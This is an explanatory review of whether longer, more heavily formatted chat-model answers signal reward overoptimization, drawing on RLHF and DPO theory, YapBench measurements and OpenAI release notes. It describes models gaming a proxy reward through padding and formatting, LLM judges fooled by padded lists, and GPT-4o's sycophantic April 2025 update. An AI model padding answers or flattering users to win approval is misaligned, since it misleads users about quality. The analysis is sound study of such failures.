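# Growing length and formatting in chat models as a sign of reward overoptimization

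## What would make longer, more formatted answers a sign of overoptimization?

Reward overoptimization is a failure in machine learning in which a developer trains a system to raise a measurable score that stands in for some quality, and keeps going after the quality itself stops rising or begins to fall. Researchers call the score the proxy and the quality the gold, and they treat the failure as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. For chat models such as ChatGPT, part of the proxy comes from judgments of which of two answers is better. Those judgments tend to favour answers that are long, cheerful and full of headers, bold text and bullet points, so training on them could make answers longer and more formatted without making them better. An outsider who notices that chat models have become wordier may therefore suspect overoptimization,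 but wordiness has several possible causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

### From paired answers to a training target

A chat model starts out as a language model, a network that predicts the next stretch of text. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36) and used them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt with an answer and returns a single number.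 Finally, the chat model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The number has a definite meaning. The difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. With scores a and b,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts that Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chess ratings are also based on it. Suppose A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B. The odds are 73 to 27, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1, so A scores one point above B. If B scores one point above C, the model predicts that A will beat C about 88 times in 100, even if nobody has compared the two. The formula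 uses only wins and losses, not the reasons for them, so a vote for a tidier list raises the score as much as a vote for a clearer explanation.

Labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers whose choices were not in their training data about 70% of the time. On the many pairs where labellers disagree, a slight but consistent preference for longer answers can decide the label, and a reward model will learn that preference because it helps predict the choice. To limit overoptimization, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts from its starting point, but they still listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among the finished model's faults.

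Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. It pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The chat model is still trained to fit the preference data, so it learns any taste reflected in them directly instead of through a reward model.

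Commercial training now combines more reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning a base model on ideal responses, then applying reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. These signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but OpenAI's account does not give them.

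### Public votes and machine judges

Paired comparison also drives the best-known public rankings. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a website where a user types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, or for a tie, or for "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal the names. By January 2024 it had collected around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. The operators fit the same Bradley–Terry formula to these votes, with one score for each model where a reward model has one for each answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists conditions for trusting the result, among them that the site samples pairings without bias and that a chain of matchups links every model to every other. Both conditions can hold perfectly while the voters have a weakness for bullet points. (The site's operators later added style features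 to the regression for this reason.)

A language model can also judge answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers to a question. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The researchers also tested whether padding could fool LLM judges. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Of the three judges tested, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7% (two of 23).

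### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a proxy reward diverges from the gold reward as optimization proceeds. This requires measuring the gold reward repeatedly, and human labels are too expensive for that. The researchers, who were at OpenAI, instead used the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then compute the gold reward at any point during optimization.

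They applied pressure with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. A larger n means more pressure. They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2.

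The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked and came down. Two formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. Roughly, α sets how much optimization raises the gold score at first, and β sets how quickly that benefit shrinks. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to its starting value by d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000, which supports it better than a fit after the fact would. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. In this setting, the drift penalty that the InstructGPT team had relied on worked much like stopping early.

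Gao and colleagues use answer length as an illustration. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and optimization pushes the chat model to write answers so long that this is no longer true. In a footnote, the researchers add that they had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They give no figures.

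This work is the origin of the idea, but it tells us little directly about a product on sale in 2026. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the "ground truth" was itself a model standing in for human labels. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the design therefore leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. For length, that mismatch may be the larger part of the problem. If labellers overrate long answers, a gold model trained on their labels will too, and the gold score could keep rising while answers get worse for the reader.

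Not every flawed proxy produces a peak. The simplest counterexample, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), is a proxy that equals the gold score plus a constant. It misscores every answer but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it can do no systematic harm. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors line up with what optimization favours. The pattern also occurs without an explicit reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied it in DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it can begin before training completes one pass through the data. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh judgments slows the process, but the gains shrink each round.

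### Four reasons for a longer answer

Nobody outside a company can draw this curve for its chat model, because the reward signals and intermediate versions are private. Researchers can test published reward models, however. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a test set that includes pairs that reveal whether a reward model scores length and formatting above substance. For commercial systems, outsiders can count the words, headers, bold phrases, list items and emoji in the answers and compare one release with the next. But at least four different histories would produce the same counts.

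Longer answers may simply contain more useful content. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways of grading, used answers generated at set levels of quality. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that people judged, so always choosing the longer answer would have been almost perfectly accurate. The human judges picked the better answer 66.9% of the time. The researchers then regenerated weaker answers to make them longer than the better ones, but they concede that even this does not isolate a bias towards length, because the rewriting may also have changed the quality.

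The developer may also have chosen the style. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, count personality and style among the defaults it covers. *Introducing the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, summarizes the first version as asking for answers that are "thorough but efficient". OpenAI says a later version gives default guidance on formatting, including neat bullet points. Neither version tells models to write at length, but both show that a company sets style on purpose. If a company asks for headers and gets them, the headers are not a sign of overoptimization.

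A further possibility is that the judgments are biased towards length. This needs a careful definition, because a preference for complete answers is no bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) works with school mathematics questions, whose answers one can pad or compress while they stay correct, and counts it as bias when length moves the reward with correctness held fixed. Results on LLM judges are mixed:

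- *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges favoured padded answers, while Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, and warns against generalizing from that.
- In medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) associated a doubling of length with a gain of 1.31 places in rank, though longer medical answers may well be fuller ones.

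The report on the French government's arena, *compar:IA* (2026), cautions that human voters may vote for longer answers with more emoji even when the quality of information is similar, and that this is hard to separate from genuine preference.

Overoptimization requires such a bias, and a developer must also have trained a model on the biased judgments until quality stopped improving. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found in clinical comparisons that the preferred answers were systematically longer, and that preference conflicted with the scores for safety-critical quality. That is good evidence of a faulty proxy, but it doesn't show how different amounts of training on that proxy would affect a model. Biased labels can make a chat model too wordy while its answers are still improving overall. Such a model would be on the rising side of Gao and colleagues' curve, so its wordiness would be a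 flaw but not yet a sign of overoptimization.

### What the evidence has to establish

Growth in length or formatting is a sign of overoptimization only if it happens under optimization, it raises the proxy score, and independently measured quality does not rise with it. A plateau in quality is enough, since Rafailov and colleagues also count cases where the proxy rises while true quality stays flat.

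The word "independently" matters here because the people checking a reward model may share its labellers' biases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a high reward against held-out human judgments, among other tests. That will expose a reward model that has learned its labellers' preferences incorrectly, but not a fondness for long answers that labellers and checkers share. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, with flattery rather than length, after an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it, found it markedly sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days, and more votes of the same kind would not have caught the fault.

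Counts of words and headers across releases can provide evidence only for the condition about growth, and that condition is fully met only if the growth came from preference training rather than a style guide. Training experiments that vary only the preference signal can test whether it caused the growth and how the proxy score was affected. The effect on quality is harder to establish because successive releases also differ in size, data and much else, so a new model may give longer and better answers even if the extra length contributed nothing to the improvement.

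## Have successive chat models become longer and more heavily formatted?

Chat models' responses have not grown steadily longer from one release to the next. The broadest public comparison measures how much models pad very short answers. On that measure, OpenAI's models became much wordier in 2023 and have since reversed most of that increase, while other companies' models have moved in both directions. Changes in formatting and emoji use are harder to judge because nobody seems to have published a count that tracks them across dated releases. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's announcements about its own updates.

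### How YapBench measures padding

A raw word count can't separate padding from useful content. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, get around this with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Sixty of them are vague or empty messages, such as "help", a lone "42" or a string of emoji, where the researchers want a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions with one short answer, and 118 ask for a single command or line of code. For each prompt the researchers wrote a minimal answer, the shortest one they still judged correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on the prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that:

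excess = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer)

When asked "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Jupiter", the minimal answer at seven characters, and scored 0. Gemini 3 Pro began with "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." and then added three bullet points about the planet's size. Its first sentence has 50 characters and would score 43 on its own. An excess of 40 or 50 characters on a factual question is therefore about one ordinary sentence, which few readers would call padding.

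An excess in the hundreds can include a lot of material the user didn't request. When asked for the Git command that displays the status of a project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two-word command under a heading, then explained what it shows, made up some example output and listed several variations.

The researchers average the median excess in each of the three categories to get a single YapIndex. GPT-4 Turbo's medians were 78.5 characters on vague messages, 63 on factual questions and 616 on code, so its index is (78.5 + 63 + 616) / 3 = 252.5. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the score. The researchers tested 62 models, some both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, for a total of 76 entries. The index runs from 22.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the test, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese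 company Z.AI.

### From one release to the next

The table lists the main product lines by release, oldest first, and leaves out entries with reasoning mode on. All figures are excess characters. Each ± figure is half the width of a 95% interval, which the researchers estimated by repeatedly resampling the prompts.

| Line | Model | Vague messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
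|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 ± 4.8 |
| | GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 ± 20.6 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 252.5 ± 36.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 ± 16.6 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 | 168.0 ± 19.6 |
| | GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 ± 22.8 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 214 | 44 | 77.5 | 111.8 ± 22.6 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 ± 16.7 |
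| Claude Sonnet | 3.5 | 132.5 | 180.5 | 286 | 199.7 ± 24.5 |
| | 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 ± 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 3.5 | 168 | 280.5 | 755 | 401.2 ± 25.4 |
| | 4.5 | 231 | 125 | 643.5 | 333.2 ± 26.7 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 ± 28.9 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0 | 273 | 40 | 666.5 | 326.5 ± 87.0 |
| | 2.5 | 482.5 | 42 | 107 | 210.5 ± 84.2 |
| | 3 | 426.5 | 120.5 | 471 | 339.3 ± 50.4 |
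| Gemini Pro | 2.5 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 ± 98.2 |
| | 3 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 ± 63.1 |
| GLM | 4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 ± 487.2 |
| | 4.6 | 1,064 | 410.5 | 1,317.5 | 930.7 ± 244.3 |
| | 4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 ± 40.8 |

The index for OpenAI's models rose about elevenfold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, then fell by about two thirds by GPT-5.2. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain these changes, since the intervals for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 don't overlap. The differences among the three GPT-5 models are small enough to be noise.

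The average also combines opposite trends. Nearly all of its rise and fall came from the code category, which includes shell commands, where the median excess went from 14 characters to 616 and back to 21. On vague messages such as "help", the excess dipped with GPT-4o but otherwise climbed until GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 still writes about ten times as much excess text as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The choice of test prompts therefore determines whether OpenAI appears to have fixed the problem or made it much worse. I would trust the code result more as a sign of padding, because a user who types almost nothing may want some suggestions. Even so, it is hard to defend Gemini 3 Flash's reply to "42", which covered Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows, baseball, Spider-Man and the code for an asterisk.

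No other model line in the table shows the same rise and fall. Claude Sonnet became wordier and Claude Haiku became less wordy. Claude Opus 4.5 is far terser than the other Claude models, but the test has no earlier Opus to compare it with. Gemini Pro's index fell by more than half. Gemini Flash's fell and then rose again, but the intervals are so wide that the dip is doubtful. Meta's models changed little, from 312.8 for Llama 3.3 70B to 342.8 for Llama 4 Maverick (the public model, not the version Meta entered in Chatbot Arena). The oldest Claude in the test is version 3.5 and the oldest Gemini is 2.0, so YapBench can't show whether Anthropic's or Google's models grew wordier in 2023, as OpenAI's did.

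GLM's fall from 1,427 to 66.3 is the largest change in the table, but it may partly be an artefact of measurement. Borisov and colleagues exclude a model's reasoning from the count only when the provider reports it separately, so a model whose provider mixes reasoning into the visible answer would get an inflated score. It is unclear whether this affected the earlier GLM models. Still, GLM-4.7's score of two excess characters on code shows that a developer can remove this kind of padding almost completely.

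### A weak overall trend

Borisov and colleagues plotted the index against release date for the 57 models with known dates and found a mild upward trend, with a correlation of 0.21. They take this as a sign that unwanted length tends to increase over time, but note that models vary widely. Release date accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the index. With 57 models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.45, which includes zero. That interval is too narrow because it assumes the models are independent, and many of them come from the same few companies.

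Two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, may also account for much of the upward slope if they are among the 57. They rank first and third for brevity, and they are two of only three models in the test from before 2024, all from OpenAI.

The choice of model within a generation matters about as much as the generation. GPT-4.1 mini scored 75.7, less than half the score of the full GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 mini scored 250.5, well over twice the score of the full GPT-5. The score therefore rose steeply from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 mini, even though it fell between the full models. Switching on reasoning mode also changed the index substantially, cutting DeepSeek V3.2's from 426.2 to 215 and raising Qwen-Plus's from 267.3 to 800.3. A new default model often differs from the old one in both size and reasoning setting, so the change users notice may not come from different preferences in the training data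 or a new style policy.

### What short prompts leave out

YapBench measures chat products only indirectly. The researchers sent their prompts through an API, the interface for programmers, without a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a company puts before a user's message. Those instructions can change the style of the same underlying model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a system prompt update in January 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. ChatGPT users would have seen the change, but a test without a system prompt would miss it. A model's name can also cover several versions. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly in 2024 and 2025, including its use of emoji and headings, but YapBench has only one score for it.

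The test doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that almost any chat model can handle such easy questions. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of Australia?", but it means the results can't show whether models that write more are also right more often. Borisov and colleagues also acknowledge that the minimal answers are a matter of judgment, since no agreed standard exists for how long an answer should be.

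The larger gap is in the kinds of task covered. A model could stop explaining one-line commands and still write longer travel plans, essays and medical explanations every year. Smaller datasets provide some evidence about other tasks, and they don't point to general growth either.

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave shorter answers than GPT-4.1 to multiple-choice questions in two test scenarios. In the first, the median first answer had 1,432 characters with GPT-4.1, 602 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and between 184 and 385 with GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. In the second, the figures were 642, 333 and about 200. The smaller models' answers also got shorter. In the first scenario, GPT-4.1 mini had a median of 801 characters, while GPT-5 mini's median never exceeded 376. On YapBench, the excess more than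 tripled between these same two small models, so even the direction of change depends on the prompts.

In *VERA-MH* (2026), which simulated mental-health conversations with a second language model playing the user, the average reply from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 19% shorter than Sonnet 4's, and the median reply was 28% shorter. On YapBench, Sonnet had become wordier between versions 3.5 and 4.5. These results don't contradict each other, because they cover different versions and tasks, but together they make it hard to claim that Claude's replies have simply been getting longer.

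Older chat models also gave overlong answers. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) used ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found that most answers were substantially longer than the reference answers in the datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo's near-perfect record on YapBench is probably due in part to that benchmark's simple prompts.

The scores in the YapBench paper stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover 2026 releases such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to February, or GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May and advertised as less wordy. The researchers maintain an online leaderboard for newer models.

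### Headers, bullets and emoji

Length and formatting can change separately. A developer can break a paragraph into bullets without adding a word, or fill an answer with emoji while making it shorter. YapBench can't detect either change, because it ignores Markdown formatting characters, such as the asterisks around bold text and the hash signs before headers. Borisov and colleagues attribute much of the excess length on code prompts to headings, explanations and repeated code blocks, but don't count them.

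There is better evidence that formatting habits differ between companies. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained a classifier to identify which model had written each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test on four smaller open models, telling the models to write plain text without bold, lists or Markdown lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and telling them to write one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. The models evidently differ mostly in their wording, although the researchers also found that Markdown contributes moderately to the differences between models after post-training.

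That last finding means that at least part of the formatting habit comes from post-training, the stage that includes preference judgments. Post-training also includes imitation of sample answers, so those judgments may not be the cause.

Sun and colleagues studied one set of models at one time, so their work can't show a trend. They describe Claude's answers as more concise and direct, and ChatGPT's as more detailed. Yet on YapBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no more concise than GPT-4o. Anyone who claims that one company's models are wordier than others, or have become wordier, needs to specify the prompts.

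A proper comparison over time would give the same prompts to dated versions of one company's models, several times each, and count the headers, bold phrases, list items and emoji. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of stock phrases and similar habits, warns that longer answers give any pattern more chances to appear, and recommends reporting length and adjusting for it. If one release uses four emoji in a 200-word answer and the next uses six in a 400-word answer, the number per answer has risen by half, but the rate per word has fallen by a quarter. Readers may notice the larger number, but it is weak evidence that training has made the model more likely to use emoji at a given length.

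Logs of real conversations could provide a rougher series. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared chats, has timestamps for nearly all ChatGPT and Grok messages. It uses them to study response times and finds that users took longer to reply after longer answers, up to about 4,000 to 6,000 characters. Somebody could use the same timestamps to count bullets month by month, but the result would be hard to interpret because people choose which chats to share and the questions they ask change over time. A rise in bullets might only mean that more users were asking for plans and comparisons.

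### What OpenAI says it changed

Without such counts, the most direct record of changes in formatting is what OpenAI has told its users. In August 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, according to its experiments and qualitative feedback. It said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the answers got longer or more formatted, but releasing an update without knowing in detail what users prefer about it could let a bias in their judgments into the product without anyone choosing it.

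Later announcements were more specific:

- In January 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had become "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage".
- In March 2025, it said that GPT-4o was slightly more concise and used fewer emoji and "markdown hierarchies", meaning nested headings and lists.
- On 5 May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised tighter answers from ChatGPT's new default model, with less "verbosity and overformatting" and fewer gratuitous emoji.
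- On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated the same model to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".
- On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) again promised more focused answers, tighter formatting and less unnecessary detail.

These are OpenAI's claims about its own products, and they come with very little measurement. Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* reports OpenAI's claim that the model uses roughly 30% fewer words "in certain scenarios", and its reviewer also found the answers tighter in an informal test. The examples in OpenAI's own announcement are less striking. In one, a user wants to try a new tea shop. GPT-5.3 Instant answers in about 230 words and GPT-5.5 Instant in about 205, still in bullets and with more introductory lines between them. OpenAI chose this example to illustrate personalization, so it isn't a fair test of length, but it shows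 that a lot of formatting could remain in a model that OpenAI presented as less formatted.

By August, OpenAI was using GPT-5.5 Instant as its example of what to avoid. In its comparison, a user asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant answers in about 175 words, with bullets on rain, wind and temperature, while GPT-5.6 Sol answers in about 70 words without bullets. The newer answer is easier to use and puts the wind, which is the real problem, near the top. It also leaves out the older model's warning about high surf and rip currents, which is irrelevant to the question as asked but useful to a cyclist who decides to swim.

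The shorter answer also includes a weather display, which a word count would miss. Answers like this will become more common. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 introduce a version of GPT-6 that chooses between text, visuals and interactive elements such as calculators. If ChatGPT uses fewer bullets after that date, it might only have moved the same material into a diagram.

### What the cutbacks imply about the earlier growth

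The cutbacks make it less plausible that models have to become wordier as they become more capable. GPT-5.2 came out two years after GPT-4 Turbo and puts far less text around a line of code. Borisov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place, and suggest that post-training and learned response habits influence padding. They ran no training experiments, so this is an inference, but it fits how sharply scores can change between neighbouring releases.

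OpenAI's use of the word "overformatting" implies that it now thinks its earlier models used more formatting than their answers needed. This is some evidence that they did, but it is weaker than an independent finding would be, because a company launching a product has a reason to describe the last one as flawed. It also doesn't show what caused the excess. Biased votes, a style guide or bullet-filled sample answers could each have produced it, and OpenAI could have decided to cut back in any of these cases.

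OpenAI may also have had reasons to shorten answers that have little to do with quality. Longer answers cost more to produce. Borisov and colleagues estimate that, at December 2025 API prices, Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess text cost $2.71 per thousand of their prompts, the highest figure they report. That is trivial for one user, but OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT every week. Speed may be another reason. In early 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at its standard setting after observing that users preferred faster responses. That change affected reasoning, not the visible answer, but the same preference would favour shorter answers.

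OpenAI has adjusted length directly at least once. In June 2025 it released a version of o4-mini meant to "improve the length of model responses", then withdrew it less than a week later because its monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had made the answers longer or shorter. The episode is evidence that developers can choose the length of a model's answers deliberately, and that changing it may affect other behaviour.

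A developer that cuts back on length or formatting may still be training for approval. When OpenAI reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said that the update directly reflected user feedback. If enough users complain about bullets, a reward signal based on their reactions will start to penalize bullets, and answers will get plainer through the same process that may once have made them more formatted. The new reward signal would not necessarily measure quality any better than the old one. Weeks after the update aimed at bullet-heavy answers, 9to5Mac reported another adjustment to GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI said would make the model "much more fun to talk to".

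## Does training on preferences make answers longer and more formatted?

Preference training can make a chat model's answers much longer and more formatted, even when the preference judgments favour those features only slightly. The best evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training and change one thing at a time. Their experiments also show that developers can prevent much of the growth, often with little measured downside.

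### How a small bias becomes a large shift

Preference training usually trades a higher reward against a penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. A smaller weight, β, on that penalty makes it cheaper for the model to drift. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the exact solution to this trade-off. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, it is

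new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus a small bonus, b, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose also that the starting model's answers to a given prompt have normally distributed lengths, with mean m and standard deviation s, and that length is unrelated to quality. The exponential then splits into a quality factor and a length factor, and only the length factor affects how long the answers are:

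new density at length L ∝ e^(−(L − m)²/(2s²)) × e^(bL/β)

Completing the square gives another normal curve with the same spread and a mean of m + bs²/β. Training therefore adds bs²/β tokens to the average answer.

If b = 0.002, 100 extra tokens add 0.2 points of reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer of two equally good answers then wins 55% of comparisons, a bias that would be easy to miss. With s = 100 and β = 0.1, the average answer grows by 0.002 × 10,000 / 0.1 = 200 tokens, or two standard deviations. Only about 2% of the original model's answers were at least as long as the new average.

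The distance from the starting model is the square of the shift divided by 2s², which is 40,000 / 20,000 = 2 nats (units of divergence based on natural logarithms). Gao and colleagues plotted their overoptimization curves against d, the square root of this distance. Here d is about 1.4, well below the 2.4 reached by picking the best of 1,000 answers. Halving β would double the shift to 400 tokens.

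A yes-or-no feature such as a bulleted list follows a similar rule. If a list adds b to the reward regardless of the answer's quality, training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(b/β). With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold. A model that used lists in 10% of its answers would then use them in 45%, while one that used them in 1% would use them in 7%.

Real training departs from these assumptions. Answer lengths are skewed rather than normal, a reward model may stop rewarding length beyond some point, and training may end before it reaches the exact solution. The spread, s, also has to be measured across answers to the same prompt, so a model whose answers to each prompt are similar in length can shift only a little. With s = 50, the shift in the example falls from 200 tokens to 50.

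The assumption that length is unrelated to quality matters most. If better answers tend to be longer, and quality and length are normally distributed with covariance c, the shift becomes (bs² + c)/β. The part due to c is growth that readers should want, but the total shift alone doesn't show how much came from the bias.

### Early evidence on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of the improvement from preference training was due to length. They used seven-billion-parameter models from the first Llama generation, so the numbers are dated, but few later experiments separate the effect of length from other improvements so directly.

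The researchers used three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD has conversations in which a model was prompted to write both a better and a worse answer. For each set, the researchers took a model that had already learned from sample answers, trained a reward model and applied reinforcement learning. They then grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Because answers in a group are nearly the same length, length can explain little of any gain within it.

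They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. As a further check, they generated eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons won against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
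| Average tokens after ordinary training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The exact share is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty on drift, which kept the lengths closer together, 15.1% of the gain came from something other than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

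The length-only reward matched ordinary training to within two percentage points on all three datasets. The WebGPT results suggest that training for length must have changed more than the length of the answers. There, the length-only model wrote just 18 more tokens than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty on drift discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely changed on Stack.

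The win rates came from OpenAI models used in place of human judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves favour length. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have found the longer answers more useful. It does show that the learned reward models achieved little on this test beyond what a crude formula could.

### Why direct preference optimization lengthens answers too

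DPO is also subject to this problem. It has no separate reward model, but it optimizes the same trade-off between reward and distance, so the derivation above still applies.

Park and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two sets of human preferences. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 8% longer in a set of Reddit post summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. The researchers tried β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers, as the formula predicts.

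Many of the new answers were longer than almost all the answers the labellers had judged, so the labels contained little evidence about whether people would like answers of that length. A model can learn from short answers that a bit more detail helps, then apply that pattern to lengths where nobody has checked it.

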